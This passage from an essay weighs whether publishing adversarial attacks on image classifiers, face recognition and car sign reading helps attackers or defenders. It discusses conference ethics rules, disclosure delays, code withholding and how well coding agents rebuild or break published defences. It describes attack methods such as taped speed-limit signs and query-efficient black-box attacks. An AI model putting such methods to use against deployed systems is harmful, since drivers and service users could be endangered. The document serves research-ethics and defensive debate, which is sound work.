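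Gated release also works poorly for attack algorithms. A company can keep a trained model on its own servers and control who uses it, but ADBA's two core procedures take up 17 lines each in the published paper. NeurIPS requires papers to give enough information for others to reproduce the results, so a competent programmer could rebuild many attacks even if researchers kept their code private.

### What security conferences require

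Security conferences have generally asked for more. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, analysed 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences and interviewed 20 members of the field. They report that USENIX Security, one of the four, made an ethics section compulsory for 2025. The requirement surprised many authors, and the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing.

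For its 2026 conference, USENIX required an appendix of up to one page on everyone the research or its publication might affect. Authors had to describe possible harms, including those they had not prevented, and explain why they did the research and why they decided to publish it. The organisers warned authors not to decide first and then look for an ethical argument to support the decision. They also said it is sometimes right not to publish finished work, a possibility that none of the three impact statements mentions.

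In the same guidelines, the possibility that attackers will find a vulnerability on their own is instead a reason for researchers to tell the responsible company, normally as soon as they discover it. If they have not done so by submission, they need convincing ethical reasons for the delay, or the conference may reject the paper. Authors may withhold code to keep attackers from using it before defences are in place, as long as they explain why. Anyone who tests a live service must also consider the harm to its operator and other users, which is relevant to attacks that send thousands of queries to a commercial face service.

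CCS, another of the four conferences, included an ethics appendix in its 2026 template and followed the USENIX policy. Its organisers note that a university ethics board's approval is not strictly necessary and not always sufficient.

For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages the ethics appendix but no longer requires it. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of every submission and can reject a paper on those grounds. The organisers expect established research methods to need little ethical analysis and want to concentrate on new or substantial risks. Several people interviewed by Hantke and colleagues had warned that too many rules could lead to mere compliance, with researchers asking a language model to write the ethics section instead of thinking the issues through.

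The disclosure rules work best when an attack exploits one company's product. McAfee could report the altered speed limit sign to Tesla and Mobileye, and both could investigate. Tashiro and colleagues had no such company to contact, because their method works on image classifiers in general. For widespread vulnerabilities, USENIX suggests a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which could warn many vendors but would have no patch to give them. A general method may therefore reach publication with fewer practical checks than a flaw in a single car, even though attackers could use it against many more systems.

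## Whether publishing a more efficient attack helps attackers or defenders

Vendors, researchers and criminals can all read a published attack. Who gains most depends on what each could have done without the paper and on whether anyone can repair the weakness. Both factors differ considerably between a method that needs fewer queries and a flaw in one car model.

### What each side gains from a paper

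*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publishing AI research causes more misuse than it prevents. On the attackers' side, these are whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another, and whether they can understand and apply it.

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have found it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is published. A new idea mainly helps near-experts, code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train one.

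Publishing a more efficient attack helps defenders if it tells them something they didn't know or leads more people to work on a solution. It protects users only if an effective fix exists and reaches the systems in use. A website's owner can change its code in one place, but a fix to hardware may require thousands of people to act.

Researchers often defend publishing an attack by arguing that a rival group would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their advice is especially relevant to query-based attacks, which tend to improve in small steps. A team that halves the number of queries an attack needs can call its contribution minor, but three such improvements in a row cut the number by a factor of eight.

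The framework is verbal, but some simple arithmetic captures much of it. Let a be the number of attacks per month if researchers keep a flaw secret, and b the number after they publish it. Let T₀ be the number of months the flaw would last if kept secret, and T₁ the number of months it lasts after publication. Publication reduces the total number of attacks if

b · T₁ < a · T₀

Suppose a secret software bug would allow one attack a month for 24 months, or 24 in total. If publication raises the rate to ten a month but leads to a patch within one month, there are only 10 attacks. If nobody can fix the flaw and it still lasts 24 months, there are 240. (All these numbers are invented.)

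### Software bugs, master keys and recognition models

People who publish attacks often reason by analogy with software security, where researchers usually warn the vendor about a bug and later make it public. Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosure works for software because of conditions that other fields may lack. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the bug completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding software bugs themselves, so secrecy offers less protection.

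Mechanical locks don't meet these conditions. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He wrote that no simple or completely effective countermeasure existed short of replacing the master-key system, which would mean changing locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make people less secure in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software bugs does. They don't count the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth. Their main reason is that people can use AI to exploit social habits that no patch can change, such as trusting a familiar voice. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone.

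This reason does not apply directly to adversarial examples, because the target is a program that its owner can update. However, Shevlane and Dafoe also ask whether a superficial change could remove a weakness or it is part of the system's foundations. Retraining may stop one adversarial pattern, but the known defences leave the general weakness in place. A fix for face recognition or driving software can therefore spread as quickly as a fix for other software, but a complete fix is hard to find, as it is for master-key locks.

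### The case for publishing anyway

Much of this debate began in 2019, when OpenAI at first released only part of its text generator, GPT-2, because it feared misuse. Researchers who published similar models argued that malicious actors could easily build their own, that defenders need to study an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy is a poor form of security. Two master's students built and released their own version of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

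Supporters of publishing adversarial attacks have stronger evidence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective. If researchers had kept the stronger attacks secret, companies could have adopted these defences. A criminal who found the same weakness would then have been attacking a system whose operator thought it was protected.

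Supporters can also reply that defenders don't always need a patch. A bank that learns its face recognition is easy to fool can require a passcode for large transfers, and a carmaker can check signs against a map. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that solutions can come from changing institutions and habits rather than software, though they expect such changes to be slower and more expensive.

This is a strong argument for publishing attacks that test a defence as hard as possible, which usually assume full access to the model. It is a weaker argument for publishing ways to save queries, because vendors don't need them to test their own models.

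### A tenfold saving in queries and a flaw in one car

The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to a method that cuts the number of queries tenfold and to a physical attack on a named car model. RayS is an example of the first, needing about an eleventh as many queries as HopSkipJump. McAfee's taped sign is an example of the second, as McAfee named the Teslas that misread it.

| Factor | Method that cuts queries tenfold | Physical attack on a named car |
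|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Few could invent it, but they can already use slower methods | Anyone who rents the car can experiment, and may find a crude version |
| Can they apply it? | They need programming skill and a target that answers queries | They may only need to copy a pattern |
| What do defenders learn? | How low to set query limits | Which product fails, and how |
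| Does a fix exist? | Query limits and hidden scores help, but the model stays vulnerable | Retraining or a map check may stop this pattern, but perhaps not the next |
| Does the fix spread? | Many operators have to act separately | One maker can act, but older cars may need new hardware |

How much a tenfold saving in queries helps an attacker depends on how many queries the target allows. In the industry survey by Grosse and colleagues, about 24% of systems allowed at least 1,000 queries, and another 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Cutting an attack from 1,000 queries to 100 would therefore add fairly few targets. A further cut to 10 could add more, because another 16% of systems allowed some queries but fewer than 100.

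Making fewer flagged queries also reduces the resources needed for attacks that already work. An attacker who needed 25 accounts to run RayS against a commercial image filter would need only three for an attack that made a tenth as many flagged queries.

Publishing a more efficient attack also helps defenders. A bank considering a face recognition service can only query the model from outside, as an attacker would, and an attack that needs fewer queries lets the bank test the service before signing a contract. Published query counts also help operators choose limits. A cap of 1,000 queries looks safe when the best known attack needs 3,591, but not once an attack that needs 328 is published.

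With the car, much more depends on one company. The maker learns about a specific failure it may not have known about, and it can reproduce the failure, retrain the model and send out an update. Attackers learn just as much and need less skill than the maker's engineers, because anyone who reads that a strip of tape makes the car read a 35 sign as 85 can put the tape on a sign.

Publishing the car attack therefore seems more likely to help defenders, provided the maker hears about it first and can update the cars remotely. If the weakness is in a camera that the maker can't update, the case is more like the master key. Publishing the query method probably helps attackers slightly more than defenders, because vendors don't need to save queries when testing their own models, and many separate operators would have to tighten their query limits. Any one such paper probably has a small effect,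 but it affects every system that answers queries.

### Rebuilding an attack without its code

Researchers who worry about misuse sometimes publish a paper without its code. How much protection this gives depends on how hard the attack is to rebuild from the paper. Wang, Xie and colleagues had to rebuild all three sign attacks they tested on production cars. They followed the papers closely and consulted the original authors. The table compares their results with the published ones, using the same surrogate models and distances.

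| Attack | Success in the original paper | Success when rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% |

Two of the rebuilt attacks came within three percentage points of their published results, and the rebuilt SIB attack did 24 points better. Wang, Xie and colleagues think the differences most likely come from settings and from the photographs used to make the patterns robust. An attacker only needs a pattern that works, whether or not it matches the published result. Two of the rebuilt patterns defeated one car's stop sign recognition on every run, so the missing code did not protect that car.

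This is good evidence that specialists can rebuild an attack when the original authors answer their questions, but weaker evidence about criminals, who would usually have neither the experience nor the help. Specialists also fail fairly often when they work without the authors' code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-running effort to reproduce machine learning papers this way, which succeeded for 162 of 255 papers (64%).

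Releasing code helps attackers less than one might expect, because research code quickly stops working. Carlini, Rando and colleagues selected 211 defence papers with public code, but could get the code to run for only 46. Most of the rest still failed after a few hours' work because the code relied on outdated software libraries or lacked instructions. A criminal who downloads the code for an old attack may well have the same trouble.

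### What coding agents can rebuild

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, could supply the skill that many attackers lack. This would widen what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone to include people who couldn't have implemented a paper themselves.

Agents have become much better at writing the code for a paper. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers without looking at the original code. They worked with the papers' authors to divide the task into 8,316 requirements and scored each attempt by the weighted share of requirements it met. The best agent scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, machine learning doctoral students scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while an agent scored 26.6%.

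In an easier version of the test, graders check whether the code looks right, but nobody runs it. The highest score reported in 2025 was 43.4%. In August 2026, the model developer Qwen reported 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A different AI model graded the 2026 attempts, so the scores are not fully comparable, but the change of grader is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

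Code that looks right may still not work. In 2025, scores on the easier version predicted scores on the full test only weakly. If the relationship that Starace and colleagues found for one model still held, 93% on the easier version would correspond to about 47% on the full test. This estimate is very rough because the agents have changed so much since then.

Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues used a stricter standard. Each agent had to reproduce one main result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, within a set tolerance, and a separate AI model checked the logs to see how the agent got its number. The best agents succeeded on 41% of papers released with code, data and trained models, but on only 15% of papers without code. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), an earlier test, also found that agents' success fell quickly as researchers hid more of a paper's code.

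Withholding code therefore still made a large difference to these agents in September 2026. But the researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and ran each agent only once per paper, so the figures probably understate what the strongest agents can do.

People working with agents had similar results. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to check papers from a leading machine learning conference. They fully reproduced 266 of 2,226 papers, about 12%, and verified at least one claim in 51%. Missing code and data were among the obstacles.

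An attacker could tolerate a low success rate because each attempt is cheap. The runs by Salunkhe and colleagues cost $12.21 on average, and 13 of the 132 attempts without code succeeded. If those attempts cost as much as the average run, each success cost about $124. But more attempts on the same paper might not help if it leaves out details that no agent can guess.

Attack papers may also be easier to reproduce than most. The agents' most common mistake, made in 38 of the 132 attempts without code, was to write a method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. An agent building an attack can check its work by testing whether the altered picture fools a model. Attack procedures can also be short, like ADBA's. None of these tests measured how well agents reproduce attacks on face recognition or driving systems.

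In the closest measurement, Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents a paper on a defence and its code, and asked for images that would defeat it. One agent broke 75% of defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of those in ordinary research code. In the later conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of those in research code.

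In the earlier tests, giving the agents a published paper that explained how to break the defence did not significantly improve their success rate. The agents were probably limited more by their programming skill than by a lack of ideas. As that skill improves, a published idea may become more useful to them, until they are good enough to find the attack without it.

Withholding code probably now delays fewer people, and for less time, than it did in 2020. It protects least against query-based methods, which someone can build and test entirely on a computer. A physical attack still has to work in the real world. Wang, Xie and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to put up the signs and drive past them, which an AI agent can't do. But someone who can copy a finished pattern from a photograph doesn't need the code, so researchers who want to withhold part of a physical attack should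 start with the printable pattern.

### Warnings, anonymity, delays and defences

Warning the maker first helps only if publication waits until the maker can fix the problem. Suppose again that there is one attack a month while a flaw is secret and ten a month after publication. If a carmaker needs six months to repair its cars after hearing of the flaw, the invented numbers work out as follows:

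| Choice | Attacks before the repair |
|---|---|
| Publish at once | 60 |
| Warn the maker and publish after one month | 51 |
| Warn the maker and publish after six months | 6 |
| Tell nobody, so that the flaw lasts 24 months | 24 |

One of the students who rebuilt GPT-2 criticised OpenAI's delay of several months, noting that delays for software bugs often last only about a month. In this example, publishing after a month is worse than not publishing at all, because the repair takes much longer. But a maker has less reason to hurry if it expects researchers to wait indefinitely, so a fixed publication date that allows enough time for the repair is probably better than an open-ended promise to wait.

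Companies have responded differently to these attacks. The bank that accepted Jake Moore's AI-generated face blocked the method, Tesla dismissed the false lane markings, and neither Tesla nor Mobileye announced a fix for the older cameras that misread McAfee's taped sign. These few cases fit Shevlane and Dafoe's point about central control, since a bank can change its own identity check in a day, while a carmaker has to reach cars it has already sold.

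Wang, Xie and colleagues reported their results to the makers of all four cars they tested, including the one that failed. Under an agreement with the companies, they listed five models without saying which four they had tested. Such an agreement may make companies more willing to cooperate, and it stops a casual reader from identifying the vulnerable car. A determined attacker could rent and test all five models, but a family choosing a car is unlikely to, so anonymity keeps more information from buyers than from serious attackers.

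*ExploitBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws, reproduces submission rules that encourage authors who withhold code to provide a partial or redacted version so that reviewers can still assess the method.

Researchers can also share code only with people they have checked. The team behind Grover, a generator of fake news articles built to study disinformation, initially gave its larger models only to researchers who asked by email, and released them publicly several months later. Sharing the code for an adversarial attack this way would let vendors and other researchers test their systems before any public release. But somebody has to check the requests, and a single recipient who passes on the code can undo the restriction.

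Publishing a defence alongside an attack helps vendors respond, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn that attackers can learn from defensive research too. When Grover's developers filtered its articles with a detector, the ones that passed were harder to detect unless the detector was then trained on many of them. Attackers could likewise test their adversarial patterns against a published detector. Researchers therefore need to test their defence against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. The thirty broken defences show how often such tests were too weak.

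### Legal risk for researchers who test products

A researcher who tests a product may break the law even if they plan to report every flaw to its maker. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits damaging a computer or accessing one without authorisation. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) warns that studying the security of any operational system could violate it. Critics have long argued that the law's broad scope and heavy penalties discourage security research.

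An altered picture might count as harmful code. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) suggests prosecutors could argue that someone who submits one to a bank has knowingly transmitted code, and that the bank's financial loss is the damage. By the same reasoning, stickers on a road sign could count as code that damages a car, since the car contains a computer. The commentary accepts that the law may not fit such attacks well, because lawmakers did not have them in mind when they wrote it.

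The risk of prosecution has since fallen. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes a May 2022 US Justice Department policy that federal prosecutors should decline to bring charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing their account for breaking its terms of service. A team that sends thousands of altered faces to a commercial service is more exposed to these responses than one that drives a rented car past its own signs on private land.

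*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) finds that the risks under anti-hacking law, copyright law and terms of service are now better understood and in some respects much smaller. It focuses mainly on research that involves deception, which can raise separate problems under anti-fraud laws. Tests of face recognition products often involve deception. For example, Kim and colleagues posted false profile pictures on dating apps, and Moore opened a bank account for a person who did not exist.

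These laws mostly discourage people who plan to publish under their own names, since criminals have already decided to break the law. A doctoral student may avoid a project that could lead to a lawsuit. The student's safest choice is to attack a public model on their own computer and publish a general method, even though testing a product would help its maker fix many more flaws. Companies could reduce the legal risk of product tests by stating in advance which tests they authorise, how to report a flaw and how long they need to repair it.
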